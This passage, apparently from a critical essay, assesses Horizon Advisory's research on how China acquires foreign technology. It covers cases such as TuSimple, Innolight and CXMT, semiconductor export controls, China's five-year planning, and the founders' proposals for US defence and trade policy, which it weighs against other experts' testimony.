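TuSimple, a developer of self-driving trucks, started in 2015 with Chinese capital and offices in China and the United States. De La Bruyère argues that its American presence helped it raise money and find partners, and gave it access to technology and data that "ultimately made their way to China". She cites a May 2025 investigation by the *Wall Street Journal*, which reported in its headline that the start-up had siphoned trade secrets to Chinese companies.

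That is serious evidence of a transfer, but the case does not fit her argument well. She uses it to illustrate minority and limited-partner stakes that American regulation does not cover, but siphoning trade secrets is illegal. CFIUS had also examined TuSimple's Chinese investment, and in February 2022 the company signed a national security agreement with the US government that restricted access to its data. Any transfer after that date would suggest poor enforcement, which a wider definition of reviewable investments would not fix.

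### Bring In

"Bring In" covers how China attracts foreign technology. A foreign company that wants Chinese customers may have to form a joint venture, transfer technology or store its data locally. Cheap suppliers, subsidies and industrial zones encourage companies to put factories and laboratories in China, and other incentives attract foreign investment in Chinese technology companies. De La Bruyère also lists conferences and trade fairs. In her account, the foreign company earns good money for a few years while its Chinese partners and employees learn enough to overtake it.

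#### Eli Lilly in Zhangjiang

In the early 2000s the American drug maker Eli Lilly set up an outsourcing company in Zhangjiang, a high-tech park in Shanghai, and moved part of its research there. De La Bruyère attributes the move to government incentives and low costs, and says it helped start China's contract research industry, in which companies run experiments for drug makers. Other multinationals followed, and some of their former employees founded Chinese competitors, which then benefited from state funding and preferential policies.

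The transfer here was mostly of skill and experience. The testimony names no drug, patent or process that Lilly lost, and its cited source is a 2020 Chinese trade article about another company's new research centre. The sequence is still believable, because experienced staff in technology clusters often leave large companies to start their own, and a local government that wants an industry has good reason to help them. But Lilly also got cheaper research, and the testimony doesn't weigh that benefit against the later competition.

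#### Innolight

The Suzhou company Innolight makes optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light so that data-centre servers can exchange data over fibre. De La Bruyère describes it as a case of both Go Out and Bring In. Its founder worked in the United States and returned to China in 2008 under a government talent programme. The Suzhou government and Acorn Campus Ventures, an investor with a presence in California, backed the new company. Alphabet's growth fund invested in 2014. Innolight has a research centre in the United States. De La Bruyère also cites a Chinese broker's report that it supplies Google and Amazon.

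The documents establish that Innolight has state support, American capital and American customers, but they contain less evidence that it acquired American technology. De La Bruyère says these relationships give Innolight access to American know-how, but she identifies none that it obtained. She also says state support lets it prevent "any real challenge" from foreign competitors, without giving the size of the subsidies or comparing Innolight's prices with theirs.

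The Pentagon added Innolight to its list in June 2026, and the chair of the House Select Committee on China urged American companies to cut ties with the newly listed companies. Innolight replied that it is neither a military company nor a military-civil fusion enterprise, and that its orders and production were normal, according to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 (2026).

### Semiconductors and the Chip Risk Monitor

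Chips were the founders' most sustained subject in these years. In their House statement, de La Bruyère and Picarsic describe the origins of ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which makes DRAM, the memory that holds data while a device is running. CXMT began in 2016 as the "506 Project" in Hefei, with about 54 billion yuan of local money, backing from the central government's chip fund and managers from SMIC, a large state-backed chip maker. It was mass-producing memory by 2019. They mistakenly call the city of Hefei a province, and they give no source for their claim that CXMT is "closely integrated" into military and surveillance systems. Their account of CXMT's origins is still the clearest example of state direction in their work from this period.

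They concluded from this that the United States should restrict exports to whole sectors. It was restricting them one company at a time, and China could always bring forward another company.

Horizon Advisory's *Chip Risk Monitor* scores individual companies. The first scorecard, from September 2023, covered CXMT, Huawei, SMIC and the memory maker YMTC, and the firm later added the equipment maker Shanghai Microelectronics and a military chip company belonging to AVIC. Analysts score each company's closeness to industrial policy and its ties to the military and surveillance agencies, then weight the two equally to get "objective risk". They likewise weight financial performance and global profile equally to get "contamination risk", the chance that foreign supply chains and investors are exposed.

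This is a reasonable way to warn a purchasing manager. It is much less useful for finding out whether technology has moved, because a company can presumably become a greater contamination risk just by selling more abroad. Horizon Advisory also has a commercial interest in such warnings, as its February 2024 newsletter recommends "proactive supply chain vendor vetting, like that provided by the Horizon Advisory team".

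In its newsletters, Horizon Advisory applies its founders' older argument about scale to chips. In the December 2023 issue, it criticised American export controls for focusing on the most advanced AI chips, because the PLA can also use ordinary ones, such as those made for cars. A month later, it noted that SMIC had tied for third place among the world's chip manufacturers and suggested that this might matter more than SMIC's technical breakthroughs.

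CXMT's later growth gives that view some support. The company raised its share of world DRAM revenue from under 1 percent to 8 percent in four years, according to Counterpoint Research's *ChangXin Memory Technologies Vendor Profile*, without the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. But CXMT had to do hard engineering to make competitive memory with older tools, not only apply other people's inventions.

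Researchers outside the firm are less sure that military-civil fusion can remove China's remaining bottlenecks. *How Military-Civil Fusion Steps Up China's Semiconductor Industry* (2022), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, found that know-how bought or taken from abroad had so far failed to produce real innovation at home. The military helped as a dependable customer for companies that could not yet compete, but its purchases were small. The paper cites a projection that military chip purchases would peak at about $853 million, compared with the more than $300 billion of chips China imported each year.

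*From Military Dominance to Military-Civil Fusion*, a more recent study from the Stockholm institute ISDP, describes an industry that civilian companies now lead and the armed forces try to steer. It concludes that it is uncertain whether fusion will overcome the "chokepoint" problems. MERICS, a German research institute on China, reports that China still lacks the tools to make advanced chips, although SMIC has produced a 7-nanometre chip for smartphones.

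CXMT sued in August 2026 to contest its place on the Pentagon's list, saying that it makes chips "for civilian and commercial use, not for military use", according to The News International's *CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese Military Company' blacklist designation* (2026). A Shanghai lawyer quoted in *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026) expects the case to test whether broad ties to the industry ministry or the state-asset regulator are enough for a listing. CXMT was built with state money, but that does not prove that it works for the PLA.

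### State direction or ordinary business

When technology ends up in China, De La Bruyère often infers from this outcome that Beijing arranged it. The evidence for that inference varies from case to case.

She cites no official instruction or state funding in the cases of Terrafugia and TuSimple. A private car maker that buys a failing start-up and moves the work closer to home is doing what many parent companies do. Lilly responded to official incentives, but it might have gone to Shanghai for the low costs alone. The state's role is clearer in the later growth of Zhangjiang's drug companies, which received public money.

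Innolight had state help from the start. But the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology named it a "single champion", a title for leading manufacturers, only in 2022, fourteen years after the company was founded and eight years after Alphabet's fund invested. The title looks more like recognition of Innolight's success than a cause of it. Foreign initiative also matters in the venture capital examples. The founders place Qiming Venture Partners in China's industrial policy system because it has managed funds for an industrial park in Suzhou. According to The Wire China, the firm began when Gary Rieschel, a Westerner who had worked at SoftBank, found a Chinese partner.

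The evidence of official intent is stronger for state funds. The FDD memo cites Qi Bin, CIC's deputy general manager, as saying that investment partnerships with developed economies should help China obtain advanced technology. His statement shows the partnerships' purpose, but not whether any given deal achieved it.

A researcher could test whether state backing frees Chinese buyers from market forces by comparing their purchases with Japanese or German purchases of similar start-ups. If it does, Chinese buyers should pay more than other bidders for companies with useful technology, or keep unprofitable ones for longer. The testimony gives no prices, so it doesn't show whether the buyers were following a state plan or taking a bargain.

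Who owns sensitive technology still matters, even if nobody in Beijing ordered its purchase. Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai (2022) argue that since the mid-2000s the Communist Party has increasingly put political control and risk management ahead of growth. A company may later have to share technology that it bought for commercial reasons.

### Protecting the market

The founders, de La Bruyère and Picarsic, changed their advice as they described the channels more fully. In 2022 they repeated their 2020 call for reviews of limited-partner stakes and asked securities regulators to make funds disclose investors tied to the party or to military-civil fusion. In 2023 they proposed presuming that any fund or company raising money from party-linked sources posed a risk, unless it could show that the money did not support China's military modernisation.

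By 2025, de La Bruyère wanted Washington to shift from protecting American technology to "protecting the American market". Under her proposal, officials would restrict Chinese investment, joint ventures, technology licences, and equipment or software that could expose American data, and would refuse permission by default. The rules would cover any company under a foreign adversary's ownership, control, jurisdiction or direction, even if it used a shell company or an American address. She would still protect military research and government-funded work, and would let agencies recover grants when fraud or negligence gave an adversary access. This approach follows from the founders' belief that most inventions leak, because a government can still decide who sells a product in its market when it cannot keep the idea at home.

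American companies would also have to choose between the United States and China. They would lose access to federal contracts and tax credits if they kept data, research or production in China, invested in Chinese entities or licensed technology to them. Her reason is that "as long as a company operates in China, it will serve China's interests."

That sentence is far too sweeping, because it does not distinguish between a laboratory that trains future competitors and a factory that makes shampoo for Chinese shoppers. The penalty would also fall on Lilly, Merck, AstraZeneca and Pfizer, which by her account still invest and produce in China. Federal health programmes might have to buy medicines elsewhere as a result. Companies that left China would lose sales that help pay for research in the United States. The testimony includes no estimate of these effects and no timetable.

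De La Bruyère accepts that the restrictions "will incur short-term costs". She proposes making production in the United States profitable through more energy and raw materials, lighter regulation, skilled workers, and training data and computing power for AI companies. She would also let technology companies merge or cooperate to match Chinese scale. These incentives might work eventually, but a ban can take effect in a day, years before new factories are built.

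Two episodes in 2026 showed how hard that gap is to manage. Shortages led companies to consider Chinese memory chips, and in July a group of senators pressed Apple not to buy from CXMT or YMTC (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). In August, the Federal Communications Commission was drafting a ban on Chinese optical transceivers, which Innolight makes. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* that Chinese companies made two-thirds of the world's supply and that American cloud companies might have borne the cost of a ban.

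The commission's final rule in September left out the transceivers. Kwon (2026), writing for the South Korean news site iNews24, noted that replacing the Chinese supply quickly would have been difficult, but that Chinese manufacturers still depend on foreign companies for some of the transceivers' most advanced components.

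## Industrial power and China's five-year plans in the work of 2024 to 2026

The founders of Horizon Advisory think Beijing wants foreign technology mainly so that China can manufacture on a scale other countries come to depend on. In *Made in China 2025*, de La Bruyère (2025) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, in February 2025 that this dependence is a form of power. A country that dominates an industry can set prices and decide which foreign companies get scarce supplies. "Reliance begets co-option," she said, meaning that the country can also count on those companies to lobby their own governments.

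De La Bruyère and Picarsic had made the argument about semiconductors three years earlier, in *Supply Chain Resilience in an Era of Long-Term, Peacetime Competition* (2022). They wrote that China had set a precedent in 2010 by cutting off rare-earth exports to Japan during a territorial dispute. They also noted that Intel supplies the Pentagon but earned 26 percent of its 2020 revenue in China. In January 2022, Intel removed a mention of Xinjiang from its annual letter after a Chinese backlash. The backlash influenced what Intel said in public, but that is far less than control over the chips in American weapons.

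The 2022 paper recommended that the Pentagon check its suppliers' investors and raw materials as well as their majority owners. This is sensible advice, though some of the numbers behind it are questionable. The paper puts China's share of chip assembly and testing at just over 19 percent in 2019 and 38 percent in 2020. A share that size rarely doubles in a year, so the two figures probably measure different things. In 2025, de La Bruyère put China's share of chip packaging at "more than a quarter." The 2022 paper also says China makes 70 percent of the world's silicon, but that figure covers all silicon, and chips need an extremely pure grade.

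De La Bruyère's most developed case in 2025 was graphite, a battery material. She reported that China's share of world production had risen from about 65 percent in 2015 to about 80 percent. When American graphite producers asked for duties on subsidised Chinese imports, American battery makers opposed them. She describes the battery makers as aligning with Chinese interests, but they would have had the same reason to oppose a duty on cheap graphite from Canada. Her better evidence is that Washington barred batteries with Chinese graphite from a tax credit, then postponed the ban because there were too few other suppliers. Dependence on Chinese graphite changed American policy even without a Chinese embargo.

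Her telecommunications case is weaker. She says that China "has infiltrated basically the entire U.S. telecommunications network", but her source is a newspaper article about hackers. Hackers can break into equipment from any manufacturer, so the intrusion is not evidence that China gained access through its industrial capacity.

### What the other witnesses thought

The transcript of the commission's *Hearing on Made in China 2025* (2025) shows broad agreement that Chinese manufacturing is a serious problem for the United States. Liza Tobin of the consultancy Garnaut Global called manufacturing China's key strategic advantage and warned that American arms makers depend on a potential enemy for critical materials. But she said that Beijing had "obliterated the myth" that China can only borrow and steal technology.

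Barry Naughton, an economist at the University of California San Diego, disagreed with de La Bruyère, who had said that "China is not a market economy." He called it a market economy "at its base" and gave private entrepreneurs most of the credit for the technical advances in electric vehicles and AI. Both described a state that steers companies through incentives, and Naughton thought the steering had become heavier in recent years, so their views are closer than these statements suggest. But Naughton also stressed the resulting waste and lost productivity, which she did not discuss in her testimony.

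They disagreed much more on policy. De La Bruyère asked Congress to revoke China's Permanent Normal Trade Relations, the status that gives Chinese goods the same tariff treatment as those of most other countries. Commissioner Aaron Friedberg asked if she meant pushing China out of the international trading system. She said yes, and accepted that this would do "significant short-term harm" to American consumers and producers. She argued that gradual measures had failed because companies saw the government delay its own deadlines and did not build new capacity.

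Naughton told the commission that the United States should instead protect perhaps 20 sensitive fields and keep buying cheap Chinese goods in other fields. He would even invite Chinese companies to build solar factories in America. If cheap Chinese parts make American manufacturers more competitive, as Naughton believes, de La Bruyère's plan would hurt some of the companies it is supposed to help. Her point about deadlines is good, but it supports firm deadlines more than a complete break.

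A commissioner asked the four witnesses on de La Bruyère's panel who was winning. Three gave the United States the lead in at least some respect. De La Bruyère answered China, and said, "We can't make without China. China can make without us." Her second claim is wrong about some important products. *The Power of Innovation* (Kennedy 2026), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites an estimate that foreign suppliers provide 90 percent of the components of the C919, China's new airliner.

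### Solar, 5G and DeepSeek

In July 2025, de La Bruyère testified to the Senate small business committee that Americans had proved three technologies and China had scaled them. She offered the three cases as evidence for the founders' old argument that application matters more than invention.

Solar power fits the founders' view best. Bell Labs in New Jersey made the first practical solar cell, and China now owns about 90 percent of the supply chain, according to the testimony, which cites Horizon Advisory's February 2024 report *Out of China's Shadow*. Kennedy also counts solar as a Chinese success. Naughton says it succeeded because solar companies were fairly easy to start, so many entered, and the survivors of a brutal price war kept cutting costs as they grew. Kyle Chan, a sociologist at Princeton, told the commission that China also makes the machines that make the panels. Scale therefore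 brought technical skill, much as the founders would expect.

But solar panels give Beijing less leverage than a fuel would, because an embargo would delay new solar farms without switching off existing ones. De La Bruyère says China is using its position in solar to dominate smart grids, which would be more serious, but she gives no example.

The 5G case starts from a doubtful premise. She says that the United States "led the world in developing 5G technology" and that China then built the networks. But Tobin listed 5G among the technologies in which China had surpassed the United States, and Kennedy finds that China's growing influence over technical standards is particularly visible in mobile broadband. Huawei's patents suggest that China succeeded in 5G partly by inventing, so the case is poor evidence for the founders' argument.

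The Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with its R1 model. De La Bruyère told the Senate that with DeepSeek, China had "matched the performance of American leaders at a fraction of the price". That was roughly true of R1 on many reasoning tests when it came out, but in late 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the strongest public models, which come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

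China does lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, topped an independent index of such models on 3 December. This gives some support to de La Bruyère's larger claim that Beijing could own the "algorithm layer" on which others build their applications. But a company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers does not have to send any data to China, and Beijing cannot easily take the model back.

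Chinese AI companies also depend on American hardware. Tobin told the commission that DeepSeek used American chips, some bought legally and some smuggled. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. DeepSeek is also an imperfect example of state strategy, because Naughton described it as an independent private company with commercial and individual motives.

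### How China makes its plans

The founders' most recent paper, *Going on the Offensive*, published by the Naval Postgraduate School, is about how Beijing chooses which technologies to support. De La Bruyère and Picarsic (2026) argue that American defence buying mostly reacts to what China has already done. They want the Pentagon to read China's plans as an early warning, and then to time its own spending and announcements to influence Chinese planners.

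A Five-Year Plan takes about three years to write. Applied to the plan for 2031 to 2035, the sequence they describe would run like this:

1. **2028.** The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, reviews the current plan at its midpoint. It then commissions research for the next one.
2. **By the end of 2029.** The agency turns the research into a draft.
3. **2030.** The Communist Party's Central Committee revises the draft and issues its suggestions. The agency works these in and asks for more opinions.
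4. **Early 2031.** The government approves and publishes the plan.

The finished plan sets goals but does not allocate money. Dozens of national "special plans", along with regional and institutional ones, assign each goal to a ministry and link it to a budget.

The paper uses the National Science and Technology Major Projects to show how this works. The Five-Year Plan of 2006 announced these projects with almost no detail. A 15-year science plan then set their number at 16 and named 13, including chip manufacturing and high-resolution Earth observation. That August, another plan set goals for the 13 up to 2010. The science ministry wrote the rules for the civilian projects and assigned each one to a lead organisation, usually a government department. A project could start only after the State Council, China's cabinet, had approved its implementation plan.

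The government began a second set of major projects in 2016. One is for aircraft engines, because the airliner and the military transport plane from the 2006 programme both relied on foreign engines.

Kennedy reports that the term "military-civil fusion" has become less common in official documents since 2020, perhaps because it attracted so much foreign attention. Officials now more often use a broader phrase, "integrated national strategic systems and capabilities", so searching the current plans for the older term will miss many relevant passages. The party's October 2025 proposal for the 2026 to 2030 plan still links civilian technology to national security, singling out fields such as AI, data, biology, space and the deep sea. It also puts more weight on self-reliance than the previous plan did.

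Any method that relies on published plans is vulnerable because Chinese officials know that foreigners read them. Naughton told the commission that the successors to Made in China 2025 are more detailed about what China needs to master but omit the numerical targets that had caused an outcry abroad. If the Pentagon openly based its purchasing on Chinese plans, Beijing would have a reason to publish less, or to publish false information.

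### The hypersonic example

The paper's main example of missed early warning is China's hypersonic weapons, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. De La Bruyère and Picarsic write that one of the 2006 major projects developed these weapons, and that close monitoring of the planning system "could have provided early indications" of them.

But by the same account, the hypersonic project was one of the three that China kept secret, and it did not appear in the published plans, the official media or spending disclosures. An outsider therefore could not have learned from anything available to read in 2006 that China would invest in hypersonic vehicles, despite the claim that the 2006 projects "made clear" that it would.

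They address this briefly in a later section, where they concede that no public government plan explicitly discussed the project but say that details about it "do exist in the open source". The two Chinese articles they cite for the project date from 2018 and 2022, and their list of works also includes an October 2015 article about a Chinese hypersonic engine. All three appeared after China first tested its DF-ZF glide vehicle in 2014, too late to have warned anyone. Earlier material may exist in engineering journals or procurement notices, which the founders are good at finding, but they cite none here. The example shows only that an analyst could piece the programme together afterwards.

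It is also unclear whether the Americans were surprised because they lacked early warning. The paper cites a report that a Chinese test in August 2021 caught US intelligence off guard. By then, China had been testing hypersonic weapons for seven years, so American officials almost certainly knew about the programme. They could not have learned from the 2006 plans what one particular missile could do.

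Two of the openly named projects are better evidence. The large aircraft project produced the Y-20, a military transport plane. The project for chips and basic software supported a Chinese alternative to Windows and Intel that the armed forces now use. A careful reader in 2006 could have predicted that China would spend heavily in both fields and that the military would benefit.

### From priority to product

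Even a publicly stated priority is only a rough guide to what China will achieve. Kennedy compared the targets in five plans with the results. China missed its goal for research and development spending, as a share of the economy, in all four plans from 2001 to 2020, though never by more than a quarter of a percentage point. It beat the goal in the latest plan, reaching 2.7 percent. The plans were therefore a good guide to the direction of spending, but their targets were usually slightly too high.

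They were a much worse guide to products. Kennedy examined four industries that had all been priorities since about 2010 and received generous support. Electric vehicles and pharmaceuticals succeeded, but airliners and advanced chips did not. The state aircraft maker had delivered only 16 C919s by the end of 2024, fewer than Boeing or Airbus builds in a month. China spent an estimated $142 billion on industrial policy for chips between 2014 and 2023, yet its leading chipmaker, SMIC, remained two or three generations behind Taiwan's TSMC.

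Kennedy argues that China does best where companies can learn through small improvements and sell in huge volumes. Jet engines allow little of either. An analyst forecasting a Chinese capability would therefore need to know the industry as well as the plan. Kennedy also argues that the lists of priorities are so long that a place on one means little by itself.

The founders could fairly object to Kennedy's verdict on chips, because they judge SMIC by its market share and Kennedy judges it by its distance from the technical frontier. The chapter on military-civil fusion would be harder for them to dispute. It concludes that the policy has probably not improved Chinese weapons very much. Kennedy credits most of China's military progress to the traditional state arms makers and finds that the PLA and commercial companies still distrust each other. However, commercial companies have probably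 contributed a lot to some technologies, such as drones, satellites, reusable rockets and AI. Kennedy warns that secrecy makes these judgements tentative.

### Trying to influence the planners

De La Bruyère and Picarsic argue that Chinese planners respond to outside events, and that the response depends on when the event happens. They have three cases:

- **Israel, 2000.** Israel stopped cooperating with China on early-warning aircraft. This came well before the 2006 plan, and Chinese sources credit it with leading to the large aircraft project.
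- **Microsoft, 2008.** Microsoft began turning screens black on computers with pirated software. The plan was already in force, so the shock could only speed up the launch of the existing project for chips and software.
- **Artificial intelligence, 2015 to 2017.** Chinese engineers began pressing for an AI programme too late for the 2016 list of major projects, and the government added one in 2017.

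The pattern is plausible, but it rests on only three cases, and the first is open to doubt. Kennedy traces China's wish for its own airliner back to the 1970s, long before the quarrel with Israel. None of the three cases involved the proposed tools, which are American weapons programmes and Pentagon budgets.

Their advice divides American moves by purpose and timing. They call the scheme "notional", and these are their illustrations:

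| | Defensive | Offensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Early, when China has chosen a field but not yet spent heavily** | If China starts work on a new anti-ship missile, give American ships better camouflage and concealment. | If China invests in drone swarms, start research on weapons that attack the hubs controlling them, so that China must spend more on protection. |
| **Late, when China has the capability** | If China controls rare earths, reveal motors that work without rare-earth magnets. | In the same case, unveil an electromagnetic pulse weapon that could disable industry across mainland China. |

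The early defensive move is sound even if it influences no one in Beijing, because better-hidden ships are useful anyway. The late move is riskier. The paper proposes keeping the substitute motor hidden until China has finished paying for its advantage. But companies cannot build factories for a secret product, so the United States would stay dependent on Chinese magnets until then. The pulse weapon would threaten the civilian economy of a nuclear power, and the paper does not discuss how Beijing might respond.

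The drone example raises the biggest difficulty. If Washington announces that it will attack the swarm's control hubs, China may waste money, which is the intended result, but it may also build a swarm that works without hubs. In the paper's own cases, China tried harder to make the technology itself because Israel had cut it off and Microsoft had threatened it.

American chip controls are a larger and more recent test. Kennedy argues that they sped up China's drive for self-reliance and even showed it which technologies to work on. Hanna Dohmen, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the commission that Chinese chip factories had preferred foreign tools, which left Chinese toolmakers with few customers. After the controls, she said, factories set up pilot lines to develop domestic tools. Tim Khang of the intelligence company Strider thought China was going to do this anyway. Both can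 be right, since Beijing had the goal long before the controls, but Chinese companies had little reason to cooperate until they lost their foreign suppliers.

The controls also hurt China by denying it the most advanced machines, which it could not easily replace, and Kennedy expects the gap at the leading edge may widen as a result. An announcement about a future American weapon withholds nothing from China, so it could give Chinese planners the same motive to speed up without creating any obstacle.
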